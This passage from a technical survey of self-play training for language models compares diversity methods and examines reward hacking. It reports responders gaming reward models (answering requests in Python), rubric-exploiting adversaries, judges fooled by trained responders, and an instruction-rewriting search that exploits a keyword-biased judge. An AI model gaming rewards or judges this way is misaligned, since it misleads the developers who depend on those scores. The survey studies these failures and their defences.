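Without blocking, most of the decline happened between rounds one and two. The average solve rate rose from 0.50 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.71 to 0.92 for the 8B model. Both round-two rates were well above 0.7, the upper limit for entering the training set. The Vendi score and the generator's entropy also settled at about this point, so a safeguard that starts in round three may come too late. Self-BLEU stayed flat throughout, so a developer who watched only the wording would have seen no change.

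The jump in solve rates is strange because the generator gets no difficulty reward for questions with solve rates outside 0.3 to 0.7. By round five, only 6.4% of the 8B generator's questions were in that range. The algorithm compares questions in groups of four, so at that rate 77% of groups would contain no question with a difficulty reward. The generator may have kept repeating itself because it had almost no signal to learn from, rather than because it had found a template that was rewarded too highly.

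Blocking tokens increased variety on every measure. With 25% blocked, the Vendi score for all questions from five rounds together was 70.2 for the 4B model and 57.2 for the 8B model, compared with 52.1 and 42.2 without blocking. Self-BLEU was roughly half as high. The generators also used 36% and 52% more distinct tokens, respectively, in their final questions, even though fewer were available at any moment.

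Much of the Vendi gap was already present in round one, when the 4B scores were 61.5 and 44.6. Blocking tokens forces changes in wording, and text embeddings partly reflect wording, so some of the gap may not represent new tasks. However, Dineen and colleagues also found that epiplexity was about 35% higher with blocking. Epiplexity estimates how much learnable structure a set of questions contains from how a fresh model's predictions improve as it trains on them.

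#### A gain that depends on model size

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after five rounds.

| Responder | Before training | No blocking | 15% blocked | 25% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 30.1 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| 8B | 38.9 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 43.8 |

The 8B model gained 4.4 points over the version without blocking, but about 3.7 of those points come from three competition tests with only 100 problems in total. On the three larger tests, the average gain was 1.5 points. The 4B model's 1-point gain with 15% blocked depends entirely on one 40-problem test, and heavier blocking made the model worse. Dineen and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to express a question when some tokens are blocked.

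Greater variety also came with lower accuracy. At the end of the 8B runs, GPT-4.1-mini agreed with the generator's stated answer for 32% of all its questions with blocking and 38% without. Blocking still produced more usable questions, with 325 correct ones in the training range compared with 163 without it. But the total number of questions in that range rose by a larger factor, so the correct share fell from 32% to 23%.

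Blocking doesn't always help. When an 8B generator wrote questions for a 4B responder, blocking lowered accuracy from 38.8 to 37.4. With a 1.5B model already trained to follow instructions, self-play had no consistent benefit with or without blocking. Sampling the generator's words more randomly, as an alternative to blocking, failed immediately because at a temperature of 1.5 or more the generator couldn't produce enough properly formatted questions to fill a batch.

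### Paying more for neglected topics

Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, gives the generator a bonus for topics it has neglected. The system, called Prism, embeds about 12,500 human-written problems from the MATH dataset and divides them into 128 fixed clusters that represent mathematical topics. It assigns every generated question to the nearest cluster and keeps a running count for each cluster across rounds.

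If n is a cluster's count and n̄ the average count over all clusters, the reward is

difficulty score × (1 + 5 · exp(−n/n̄))

The difficulty score peaks at a solve rate of 0.75 and is zero below 0.5 or above 0.9. It is multiplied by 6 if the question falls in a cluster the generator has never visited, by 2.8 if the cluster has an average count, and by 1.03 if it has five times the average. A question solved 55% of the time in an empty cluster therefore earns 3.0, nearly three times as much as one solved 75% of the time in an overused cluster. This pushes the generator toward new clusters far more strongly than R-Zero's penalty does.

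Prism also starts each round's generator from a copy of the latest responder, so the previous generator's habits don't carry over. Mishra compared the topics that three generators covered.

| Generator | Clusters used, of 128 | Share of questions in the ten largest |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 89 | 61.2% |
| R-Zero | 65 | 79.5% |
| Prism | 107 | 42.4% |

R-Zero covered fewer topics than the untrained model, so its training had reduced variety. One cluster held 951 questions, nearly 50 times the average, and almost all of them were about finding the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another. Mishra acknowledges that the comparison favors Prism, because the same embedding model defines both Prism's reward and the measure of coverage.

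The effect on the responder is uncertain. After four rounds with a 4B model, Prism averaged about 2.6 points higher than R-Zero on seven mathematics benchmarks. Mishra describes the R-Zero run as a new one under matching conditions, but five of its seven scores equal the published R-Zero scores to two decimal places. The comparison may therefore mix results from different evaluations.

Mishra tested the topic bonus separately on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The bonus raised the score from 79.60 to 80.46, a gain of about four problems. Starting the generator from the responder, without the bonus, lowered the score to 79.12, and using both changes raised it to 81.02. These differences are too small to establish that either change helps. Some of the scores must also be averages or contain an error, because one attempt at each of 500 problems can only produce multiples of 0.2.

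### R-Quest: comparing random pairs

To check novelty, R-Quest uses a frozen copy of the base model to compare two questions and judge whether they have essentially the same setup and the same kind of task. Questions that differ only in their numbers count as the same, but sharing a broad topic isn't enough. The check doesn't require a map of topics or a coding model.

A batch starts with 2,048 questions, so comparing every pair would take about 2.1 million judgements. Li and colleagues instead compare each question with 8 others drawn at random from the batch, which takes about 16,000. If the judge finds any match, the question gets no difficulty reward.

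Let p stand here for the share of the other questions that the judge would call the same type, rather than for the solve rate, and let K be the number of comparisons. Each comparison misses the type with probability 1 − p, so a question passes all of them with probability of about

(1 − p)^K

| Share of the batch | Passes with K = 8 | Passes with K = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% |
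| 20% | 17% | 3% |
| 30% | 6% | 0.3% |

The check usually rejects common types but lets rare ones through, so it limits repetition without forbidding it. In the earlier example, where a familiar type gets a reward of 1 and new questions average 0.6, R-Zero's penalty lets the familiar type fill 40% of the batch before new questions get a higher reward. With eight comparisons, that threshold is about 6%.

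The formula also implies that if the judge wrongly finds a match in 5% of comparisons, a completely new question passes only 66% of the time. A small base model makes such mistakes, and each extra comparison is another chance to make one.

Li and colleagues tracked the share of the responder's training questions that belonged to the five largest task types. In R-Zero, this share rose from 17.0% in round one to 69.0% in round five, when R-Quest's was 24.0%. These figures measure variety within a single round. R-Quest has no memory of earlier rounds, so its generator could in principle repeat much the same varied batch from one round to the next.

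Doubling the comparisons to 16 reduced repetition further, most clearly in round four, where the share fell from 30.0% to 16.8%. But the responder's math scores were lower in all five rounds. Li and colleagues suspect that the stricter check also removed harder versions of familiar exercises. This seems plausible, because a student who has solved an easy geometry problem can still learn from a difficult one of the same type.

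### Does variety itself help the responder?

The methods above also change difficulty, validity or the mix of old and new questions, so better scores don't prove that variety was responsible. Dineen and colleagues tested the effect of variety most directly. They took the final questions from several 8B runs, kept only those for which GPT-5-mini independently reached the same answer as the generator, and trained a fresh 4B model on each set, outside any loop.

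The model averaged 30.1 before training. It reached 38.2 with questions from the ordinary R-Zero run and 41.3 with those from the run that blocked 25% of tokens. Both sets had checked answers, so label errors can't easily explain the difference. But most of the 3.1-point gain came from two of the seven benchmarks, one of which has only 40 problems. The sets probably also differed in size, and if the model made the same number of passes through each, it trained more on the larger one.

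Other systems lose accuracy without a reward for variety. In *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025), removing it lowered a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score across mathematics benchmarks by about 4 points. In *OpenSIR* (2025), the reward improved accuracy and nearly doubled the number of mathematical concepts the generated problems covered. R-Quest's novelty check changed mathematics scores by only about a point, and it didn't prevent the late collapse when the validity check was missing, so variety can't compensate for bad questions.

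Adding more variety may also help little beyond a certain point. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) studies a method in which a model learns from a teacher's feedback on its own answers. In mathematics, 16 questions with distinct meanings gave the same accuracy as the full dataset. With a single question, the model encountered 71.5% of the situations that the study tracked, and with 16 it encountered 98.9%. A teacher gives much richer feedback than one right-or-wrong score per answer, so a self-play loop probably needs more than 16 questions. Still, the result suggests that a few well-chosen, distinct questions can be more useful than thousands of variants.

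Adding prompts seems to keep improving open-ended performance after math gains have slowed. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares training on 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 chat prompts. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.8 to 46.4 and then 61.2, while MATH-500 scores rose only from 76.4 to 78.6 and 79.2. However, the larger sets also received more training steps, and the experiment varied the number of prompts, not their diversity. The results are a reason to take repetition seriously in open-ended loops, but they don't measure how much harm it does.

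### Can a reward for novelty produce odd prompts?

A senseless prompt is usually very different from everything before it, so an unlimited reward for distance would encourage nonsense. The methods here all limit that incentive. R-Diverse's memory penalty falls to zero once similarity is below its thresholds, so making a question even less similar doesn't raise its reward. Prism assigns every question to one of 128 human-derived clusters and gives no bonus for being far from all of them. Its bonus also multiplies the difficulty score, so a question outside the accepted range of solve rates gets no reward, however unusual its topic.

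These limits don't exclude unanswerable questions, since an ambiguous one can have an acceptable solve rate under majority voting. R-Diverse's program comparison may even hide the flaw, because its instructions tell the coding model to infer the most likely intended problem rather than point out flaws in the question. One example in the instructions asks for a velocity given a distance, a voltage and a time, and the sample answer leaves out the voltage.

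*R-Diverse* also includes a sample question that is novel and impossible, which it presents as the most advanced stage in a series of number-theory problems. The question calls a whole number n "super-divisible" if, for every divisor d of n, dividing φ(n) by d leaves a prime remainder, where φ(n) counts the whole numbers up to n that share no factor with n other than 1. Every number has 1 as a divisor, and dividing by 1 leaves a remainder of 0, which isn't prime, so no number qualifies and the question has no answer.

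Stronger pressure for variety seems to lower quality. In the final 8B runs by Dineen and colleagues, 91% of the questions in the training range were well posed without token blocking, but only 79% were when 25% of tokens were blocked. When Mishra raised the weight of Prism's topic bonus from 5 to 8, the MATH-500 score fell from 81.02 to 78.80, which Mishra attributes to the generator producing questions on obscure topics. But a weight of 1 also gave a lower score than no bonus, so the drop could be noise.

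It can also be useful to reward novelty relative to one particular text. The generator in *CompassPlay* that learned to copy its reference theorem stopped when its reward also depended on its output being different from that theorem. This prevents a known shortcut without encouraging the generator to differ from everything.

None of these methods transfers easily to open-ended prompts. A request for advice has no solution program, as Li and colleagues concede, and a map built from competition problems doesn't help with stories. In *G-Zero*, an open-ended loop, Huang and colleagues still use a wording penalty like R-Zero's, clustering prompts with a BLEU threshold of 0.5. R-Quest's comparison of pairs looks the easiest to adapt, because one can ask a model whether two requests would exercise the same skill. Someone would first have to define what counts as the same task, such as whether a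 wedding toast and a retirement speech do.

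## Can a generator profit from errors in the reward model?

In open-ended training, a reward model replaces an exact checker, and a generator can earn as much from the reward model's errors as from real gaps in the responder's ability. This incentive follows from the formulas these loops use. There is much less evidence that trained generators have acted on it, because the clearest exploits in published experiments came from responders.

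### Two kinds of error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split a judge's score for answer a to prompt x into three parts:

score(x, a) = q(x, a) + b(x) + e(x, a)

Here q is the answer's true quality, b is an offset shared by every answer to the prompt, and e is an error that varies between answers. For example, if a judge is biased toward long answers, b is negative for any prompt that requires a one-word reply.

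Suppose the responder's answers to two prompts all have a true quality of 0.7, but the judge scores every answer to the second prompt 0.3 too low. A generator whose reward is 1 minus the average score gets 0.3 for the first prompt and 0.6 for the second. Half of its reward for the second prompt comes from the judge's mistake, and training makes such prompts more common.

Which error pays depends on the reward.

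| What earns reward or selection | Offset b | Answer-level error e |
|---|---|---|
| A low average score (Language Self-Play, J-Zero) | Pays when the judge scores the whole prompt too low | Mostly averages out |
| A large gap between the best answer and the average or worst (eva's regret estimate) | Cancels | Pays |

GRPO subtracts the average score for each prompt, so an offset shared by all answers to a prompt doesn't change what the responder learns. It only rewards the generator for prompts of no special value. An answer-level error, however, remains after the subtraction and trains the responder to produce whatever the judge overrates.

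Searching more candidate answers tends to find larger errors. When a model picks the highest-scoring of K answers, Afrin and Shihab prove that answer-level error inflates the winner's score by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v bounds the variance of the error. This limit grows by only 73% from 10 candidates to 1,000. But the proof requires the same v to hold throughout the search, and Afrin and Shihab warn that co-evolving models can break this condition. A trained generator can move to prompts where the judge's errors are larger.

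### Six equally good answers

In a hypothetical example, the responder writes six equally good answers to a prompt, and the reward model adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s to each score. On average, the best score then exceeds the worst by about 2.5s and the mean by about 1.3s, so the prompt looks informative even though the responder has nothing to learn from it.

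A prompt whose answers are all equally good can even look better than a useful one. If the standard deviation of the reward model's errors, s, is 0.2, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores for the equal answers is 0.51. Another prompt might have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 and answers whose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.15. The combined standard deviation is then 0.18, and the expected gap is 0.46. An algorithm that selects prompts by this gap will tend to choose the useless one.

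More answers make the problem worse, since the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores rises to about 3.5s with 16 answers. Scoring the same answers again doesn't help, because a reward model usually gives the same text the same score and so repeats its errors.

GRPO magnifies the reward model's errors by dividing by the standard deviation of the scores. Six equally good answers whose scores differ by a hundredth of a point produce advantages as large as six answers whose scores differ greatly.

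Real reward models give different scores to answers that people rate about the same, as *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found by comparing scores with human ratings of alternative answers to open-ended requests. The same score gap also means different things on different prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 answers to each of ten prompts and found that the relation between an answer's score and its rank varied from prompt to prompt.

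Both kinds of error can affect J-Zero. Chu and colleagues reward its generator for low average scores, then train the responder on the tasks whose scores have the largest standard deviation. They reason that a wide spread identifies tasks at the limit of the responder's ability, which is true only if differences in quality affect the scores more than the judge's errors do. J-Zero's results improved for ten rounds, so most of the selected tasks can't have been chosen because of judge errors, but the experiment doesn't show how many were.

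### What went wrong in Language Self-Play

The best-known exploit in an open-ended loop comes from Language Self-Play, where the generator's reward is the negative of the responder's average score. Kuba and colleagues describe some runs that ended in "adversarial nonsense". In their main example, which used OpenAssistant's reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2, the responder learned to answer most requests in Python, even where code was clearly no use.

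The responder used that exploit, and it worked against the generator. In a zero-sum game, a trick that raises the scores of bad answers lowers the generator's reward, so the generator is rewarded for finding prompts on which the trick fails. The example shows that self-play can expose a reward model's weaknesses, but it doesn't show that the generator benefited from them.

Kuba and colleagues found that every training method they tried with the same reward model raised the reward without improving AlpacaEval results. This happened even with ordinary reinforcement learning on existing prompts, so self-play wasn't the only cause. For the published results, they switched to Skywork-Reward-V2, which they found very reliable.

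They also added a quality score. A frozen copy of the starting model scores each prompt and its answer on seven criteria, worth one point each. Two criteria are whether the prompt's task is identifiable and whether its instruction is clear, specific and well structured. The other five concern the answer, such as whether it addresses the core of the request and whether the user would like its style.

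Both players receive the quality score, so both gain when quality rises. If V is the average reward-model score for a prompt and V_Q is the average quality score, the responder earns V + V_Q and the generator earns −V + V_Q. These payoffs add up to 2V_Q, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

This discourages nonsense, but it gives the generator a new way to exploit errors. Suppose the reward model and the quality score both measured the answer's true quality on the same scale, each with its own error. True quality would cancel out of −V + V_Q, leaving the quality score's error minus the reward model's error, plus any points for a clear prompt. The generator would then get the highest reward from clear prompts whose answers the quality scorer overrates and the reward model underrates. In practice the scales differ, so true quality only partly cancels.

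Kuba and colleagues say that training with the quality score could continue "effectively, indefinitely". At first, the score had little effect on AlpacaEval results. The win rate was 40.6% with it and 40.1% without it, a difference of about four test prompts. Reinforcement learning on existing prompts gave 40.9%.

The second stage gives more support. Continuing self-play from the 40.9% model brought no gain without the quality score, but raised the win rate to 43.1% with it. Most of that gain came from Vicuna, a group of 80 conversational prompts, where the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%. This added 14 wins, compared with a net gain of about 18 across all prompts. The model got worse on Koala, which contains requests typical of chatbot users. Kuba and colleagues suspect that their method favors structured, orderly prompts, so the decline may result from rewarding that style.

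### One model in every role

*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to write questions, answer them and judge both. The judge scores answers for correctness and questions for clarity and solvability. The generator's reward is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1: the question's quality score, 1 minus the average score of its answers, and a score for correct formatting.

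The table applies this rule to invented scores for four correctly formatted questions.

| Question | Quality score | Average answer score | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| Clear and hard | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.83 |
| Unsolvable, and the judge notices | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Unsolvable, and the judge misses it | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.93 |

The generator earns the highest reward for an unsolvable question that the judge wrongly rates as clear. Even an unsolvable question that the judge rates correctly earns slightly more than an easy one. A filter keeps questions with quality scores below 0.7 out of the responder's training pool, but the generator still receives its reward for writing them.

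The judge's training doesn't correct such mistakes. It rewards the judge only for putting exactly one score in the required tags, so a wrong score earns as much reward as a right one. All three roles also share weights, so learning to write or answer questions can change how the model judges.

The system nevertheless improved for over 250 steps. Its best version, which started with 967 unlabelled questions from existing datasets, raised the average on 22 benchmarks from 55.33 to 59.87. Without the question filter, the average was 56.15. Most of the loss came on eight benchmarks unrelated to the starting questions, where the average fell from 43.96 to 35.55. (The published average for the version without the filter is 33.14, but the eight individual scores give 35.55.)

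A small model's judgement of its own questions can be useful even when nothing checks it. However, these benchmarks mostly have known answers and measure little of a model's ability to give advice or write creatively. Chen, Wang and colleagues also found that unsuitable instructions could lead the generator to write only open-ended writing questions, after which the model did worse on most benchmarks.

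### Retraining the judge

In J-Zero, the judge is a separate reward model that learns alongside the generator and the responder. Chu and colleagues train it on pairs of answers ranked without using its own scores. In one kind of pair, the responder's answer counts as better than the generator's answer to the same task, because only the responder has practised answering. In the other, an answer that the loop assembles from solutions to subtasks counts as better than one the responder writes in a single attempt.

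Chu and colleagues checked these labels against another model, Claude Opus 4.8. It agreed with 87.9% of the first kind at the start and about 66% later. For the second kind, the subtask pairs, agreement was 21.1% in round one and stayed below half until round four, then rose to 70 to 80%. Judged by Claude's labels, most of the subtask pairs in the early rounds trained the judge on the wrong preference.

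Retraining the judge still helped. With 4-billion-parameter players, the average score on three open-ended benchmarks rose from 9.58 to 20.81 with retraining, but only to 16.37 with a frozen judge. The frozen version kept pace for about three rounds and then levelled off. Chu and colleagues conclude that the responder had reached the limit of what the frozen judge could distinguish, but growing exploitation of that judge's errors could produce the same curve.

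Retraining on these pairs can't correct the offset b, which is the error that J-Zero's generator has the strongest incentive to exploit. Each pair compares two answers to the same prompt, so b cancels out of the judge's training. The generator's reward depends on average scores, so it still includes b.

### When the generator also writes the scoring rules

Some open-ended loops score answers with a rubric, a list of things an answer should include or avoid, each worth a number of points. The generator in *ARISE-RL* (2026) is trained to write tasks near the responder's limit, along with their rubrics. It can therefore influence the judge's mistakes as well as the difficulty of the task. A vague or mistaken criterion can make a task look harder or easier than it is.

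In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to repair rubrics before the responder trains on them. Their main experiments use medical requests and responders with 9 and 27 billion parameters.

1. A model retrieves medical passages and writes a task and a rubric.
2. An adversary reads the rubric and writes an answer that meets as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible.
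3. The same model writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric.
4. A judge scores both. If the honest answer doesn't win by at least 0.20, a repair step revises the task and rubric, adding only criteria that favor the honest answer.
5. The adversary attacks again, and the algorithm keeps the revision if the useless answer's lead has shrunk. After at most two rounds of repair, the task enters training.

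Another model then uses the exploits and the responder's results to rewrite the instructions for writing future tasks and rubrics.

Nearly 99% of the original rubrics counted as hackable, partly because the test is strict and a rubric fails even if the honest answer wins by 0.19. The useless answer's average lead over the honest one is more informative. With the 9B responder, the repairs that passed step 5 cut that lead from 0.43 to 0.01, and the honest answer moved ahead on a third of these tasks. The adversary still beat most repaired rubrics. After a first repair during training, it found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases.

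In one example, the task is to weigh stroke prevention against bleeding for an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat. The original rubric failed to catch two errors in an answer that miscalculated the patient's stroke risk and recommended a reduced drug dose without justification. Adding criteria for those errors lowered the responder's average reward on the task from 0.94 to 0.48.

Dai and colleagues tested the responders on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks with rubrics written by physicians. The 9B model scored 0.424 after training on unrepaired tasks and rubrics. Revising the instructions between steps, without an adversary, raised the score to 0.506, and adding the adversary raised it to 0.533. About three quarters of the total gain came from revising the instructions.

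They also collected 12,147 cases in which the answer with the highest rubric score lost to a lower-scoring one when a model compared them without the rubric. In a third of the cases, the higher-scoring answer contained wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalized. Loose wording accounted for 29%, and an incorrect or needlessly narrow answer key for 14%. Rubrics almost never failed by leaving out something a good answer should contain, so longer lists of required topics would probably help little.

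*RubricArmor* (2026) also simulates exploitation and repairs rubrics before training. Neither approach has been tested on the hardest case, a generator that learns from the responder's scores and so would have an incentive to leave loopholes. The model that writes tasks and rubrics for Dai and colleagues has frozen weights and receives no reward, so it has no such incentive.

### Has anyone measured the generator's profit?

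There are almost no direct measurements. No 2025 or 2026 study appears to have asked people to rate answers to a trained generator's prompts, then tracked how far the reward model's scores departed from those ratings during training. Chu and colleagues used a model to check their labels, Dai and colleagues used a model to sort the exploits, and Afrin and Shihab did no human evaluation.

The closest evidence comes from existing prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used 378 prompts, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models each selected the top 30% of answers across all the prompts. The selected answers had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

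Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then subtracted each prompt's average score, which they estimated from a separate set of answers. This removes the offset b, but it also removes real differences in how well models answer different prompts. The subtraction made the selected answers worse for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. So the differences in average score on these prompts contained useful information. That is mildly reassuring, but no generator had searched for prompts that would make the scores misleading.

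A reward model's reliability also varies by subject. *DualEval* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of answers where people had chosen a clear winner. A public reward model picked the same winner in 70.8% of mathematics pairs but only 57.3% of coding pairs, not far above chance. A generator could get less reliable scores by writing more coding prompts, even if each prompt looked normal.

Standard benchmarks don't establish how reliable a reward model is on the prompts a co-evolving generator writes. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests whether a reward model has arbitrary preferences among equally correct answers, but about 70% of its prompts come from people. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmark accuracy may mislead when the training prompts differ substantially from the benchmark's, and a co-evolving generator keeps changing the training prompts.

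*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a related case, in which an algorithm rewrote an agent's instructions to exploit a judge that favored certain keywords. The new instructions had the agent wrap every explanation in boilerplate full of those keywords. The judge had matched human labels 80% of the time on the small set used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 software repositories. The algorithm rewrote agent instructions rather than training prompts, so the result shows only that the same kind of search is possible.

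### How well do the defenses work?

Using several judges helps when they make different mistakes. If J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If four judges' errors each have variance σ² and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average error is 0.625σ², and adding more such judges cannot bring it below 0.5σ². In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

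They also used five judges to pick the best of 32 answers to school mathematics problems. Averaging the judges' scores raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points over a single judge. None of the more elaborate rules, including one that penalized disagreement, clearly improved on the plain average. The test was weak because the small model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time.

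More fundamentally, a disagreement penalty cannot detect an error that all the judges share equally. Afrin and Shihab prove that if every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores cannot distinguish it from an answer that really is that good. A generator under this penalty could still gain reward from shared errors, and it would lose reward for good prompts on which judges disagree because tastes differ. Agreement among judges can mislead, just as agreement among the responder's answers did when Pu and colleagues removed their filter.

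*More Convincing, Not More Correct* shows that judges from different model families can make many of the same errors. After a responder trained against its own judgement, a panel of judges from three model families accepted 65% of its wrong answers on average, and 55% in the least affected run, even though all three had to approve an answer. Training directly against the panel was worse, raising the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73% and making a larger judge outside the panel easier to fool as well.

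Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before using the responder's did work there. The judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when its instructions told it to recompute and reject if unsure. This method requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer it can match exactly, so it wouldn't help with open-ended tasks such as writing a wedding speech. On an unanswerable question, the judge might make the same guess as the responder.

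Replacing the judge with an internal signal doesn't remove the generator's incentive to exploit errors in the reward. In *G-Zero*, the generator writes a question and a hint, and earns reward when the hint changes the responder's behavior. Huang and colleagues expected the generator to inflate this reward with long hints, so they deduct 0.03 for every 100 characters beyond 200. This penalty doesn't prevent other exploits, such as writing a short, misleading hint.

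A KL limit on the generator does little to stop it from exploiting errors in the reward model, for the same reason that it does little against fluent but unanswerable prompts. The reward model may err on ordinary prompts, and a request for a one-word answer is as fluent as a request for an essay.

Fresh human labels can correct errors that all the judges share. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that outside preference data remains necessary because a judge and a responder that adapt only to each other may settle on the same shortcuts. Choices between two answers to the same prompt can correct answer-level errors, but they do not constrain each prompt's offset. Correcting the offset requires ratings that are comparable across prompts.

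Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested such ratings by training small reward models with and without a target for each prompt's average. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model with the target selected answers that people rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by the model without it. It was slightly worse at ranking answers to the same prompt (75.3% accuracy against 76.1%), so it would have scored lower on an ordinary pairwise benchmark.

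That experiment used ratings of about 21,000 answers to 5,239 prompts, and a co-evolving generator would keep moving away from the prompts people had rated. Collecting that many ratings every round would be expensive. Developers could instead collect ratings mainly for the prompts that earn the generator the most reward, where errors that benefit the generator should be most common, and include some random prompts so that the reward model doesn't learn only from extreme cases.

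## Does tying generation to human prompts or documents prevent drift?

Human material can guide the generator as well as correct the reward model. Developers can show the generator prompts that people wrote, or have it draw questions from documents. In published experiments, this anchoring slows drift and improves the responder by a few points. Nearly all of them use models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and questions with known answers. For open-ended requests, the main evidence is still eva.

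### Five kinds of anchor

Each method acts at a different point in the loop.

- Rewriting human seeds, as eva does, starts each line of edits from something a person wrote.
- Showing human examples to the generator makes similar prompts more likely, because language models tend to continue in the manner of the text before them. Training can weaken this effect if the reward doesn't depend on resembling the examples.
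- Mixing human prompts into the responder's training gives it practice on real tasks, however bad the generated prompts become. If a tenth of the training set is a representative sample of human prompts, a task that makes up 5% of those prompts will always make up at least 0.5% of the training set. The generator changes only indirectly, through the responder's solve rates.
- Drawing questions from documents gives the generator a new subject each time, and the document may also contain the answer.
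- Penalizing distance from a reference model, as Kuba and colleagues do, ties the generator to a model's habits, including its gaps. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this KL penalty as a way to stay close to the style of the starting model.

Developers can also specify what each prompt must contain. *Tool-R0* (2026) trains models to use software tools, and it specifies the subject area, the number of tools and the interaction format for its generator. Without such specifications, the generator tended to collapse onto a few kinds of task. Showing the generator unsolved target theorems, as Bailey and colleagues do, has a similar effect. Replaying old questions, as Li and colleagues do in R-Diverse, is different because it reuses the loop's own output, including any errors.

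### R-Few: a small pool of human questions

Yu, Liang and colleagues built R-Few by adding human questions to both halves of the R-Zero loop. The questions are a random 1% or 5% (about 2,300 or 11,600) of those in WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. R-Few's generator can write about any school or university subject.

1. The algorithm picks between zero and five human questions at random and puts them in the generator's instruction. With zero, the generator works as it does in R-Zero.
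2. The generator writes new questions and earns R-Zero's reward for them.
3. The algorithm pools the new questions with the human ones and keeps those that the responder solves between 30% and 70% of the time.
4. The responder trains on this selection. Majority votes provide the labels for the generated questions. The human questions already have answers, and they get extra weight.

Training alternates between 5 steps for the generator and 10 for the responder until the responder has completed 100 steps. Before self-play, the generator gets a short round of supervised training because base models often fail to follow the required format when an instruction is long.

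Yu, Liang and colleagues also describe a reward for questions whose embeddings are close to those of the human questions, but neither their reward formula nor their algorithm includes it. If they ran the published formula, the generator received no reward for staying near the examples, and only the examples themselves kept its questions close to them.

The table gives average scores on five mathematics and four general reasoning benchmarks. General-Reasoner is a model trained on the whole of WebInstruct.

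| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of WebInstruct | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of WebInstruct | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all of WebInstruct | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Few beat R-Zero with both the 4B and 8B models. With the 8B model, it also scored slightly higher than General-Reasoner, which used 20 times as many human questions, but that lead depends on AMC, a test with only 40 problems. Without AMC, General-Reasoner averages 54.9 and R-Few 54.8. Matching General-Reasoner with so much less human data is still a good result. With the 4B model, R-Few scored 3.6 points below General-Reasoner.

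#### What the ablations leave open

Yu, Liang and colleagues removed three components from the 8B version.

| Version | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Full R-Few, 5% | 71.0 | 38.9 |
| Generator not trained | 68.0 | 37.4 |
| No supervised warm-up | 69.1 | 37.9 |
| No selection by difficulty | 69.1 | 38.1 |

The R-Few paper's text reports that leaving the generator untrained lowered scores by 1.9 and 1.0 points, but its table implies drops of 3.0 and 1.5. The smaller figures match the table's row for the warm-up, so it is unclear which component matters most. According to the table, R-Few with an untrained generator still did slightly better than full R-Zero, which averaged 67.6 and 36.3 on the same benchmarks. Human questions may therefore have contributed about as much as training the generator.

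None of these versions removes the human questions from only one role, so the gain over R-Zero could come from the generator writing better questions or from the responder regularly training on correct answers. Yu, Liang and colleagues also didn't train a responder on the 11,600 human questions alone, so the results don't show how much self-play added.

#### Shorter questions and steadier wording

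R-Zero's score for variety in two-word phrases fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It then rose, but only as the questions became extremely long, and longer text naturally contains more distinct phrases. R-Few's questions stayed steady in length and variety. Going by reruns of R-Zero, both loops used a KL penalty of the same strength, so the penalty doesn't explain the difference.

Both generators wrote harder questions over time, as measured by how often a fixed model disagreed with Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers. Flawed questions also cause disagreement, so some of the apparent difficulty could come from invalid questions. R-Few clearly prevented the growth in length, but neither the disagreement rate nor the count of two-word phrases shows whether it kept the questions valid and varied.

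### SPICE: questions from a document the responder can't see

When the generator and the responder start from the same model, they start with the same information. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses documents to break this symmetry. One model plays both roles, but it has access to the document only when it writes the question.

Liu and colleagues used 20,000 documents from two collections, one of mathematical web pages and one of more general material. The generator reads a passage and writes a question with an answer taken from it, either with four options or with a short answer such as a number or phrase. The responder gets only the question, and a program compares its answer with the document's. Each new passage can introduce facts and situations that the generator wouldn't have produced on its own, and the responder no longer supplies its own labels.

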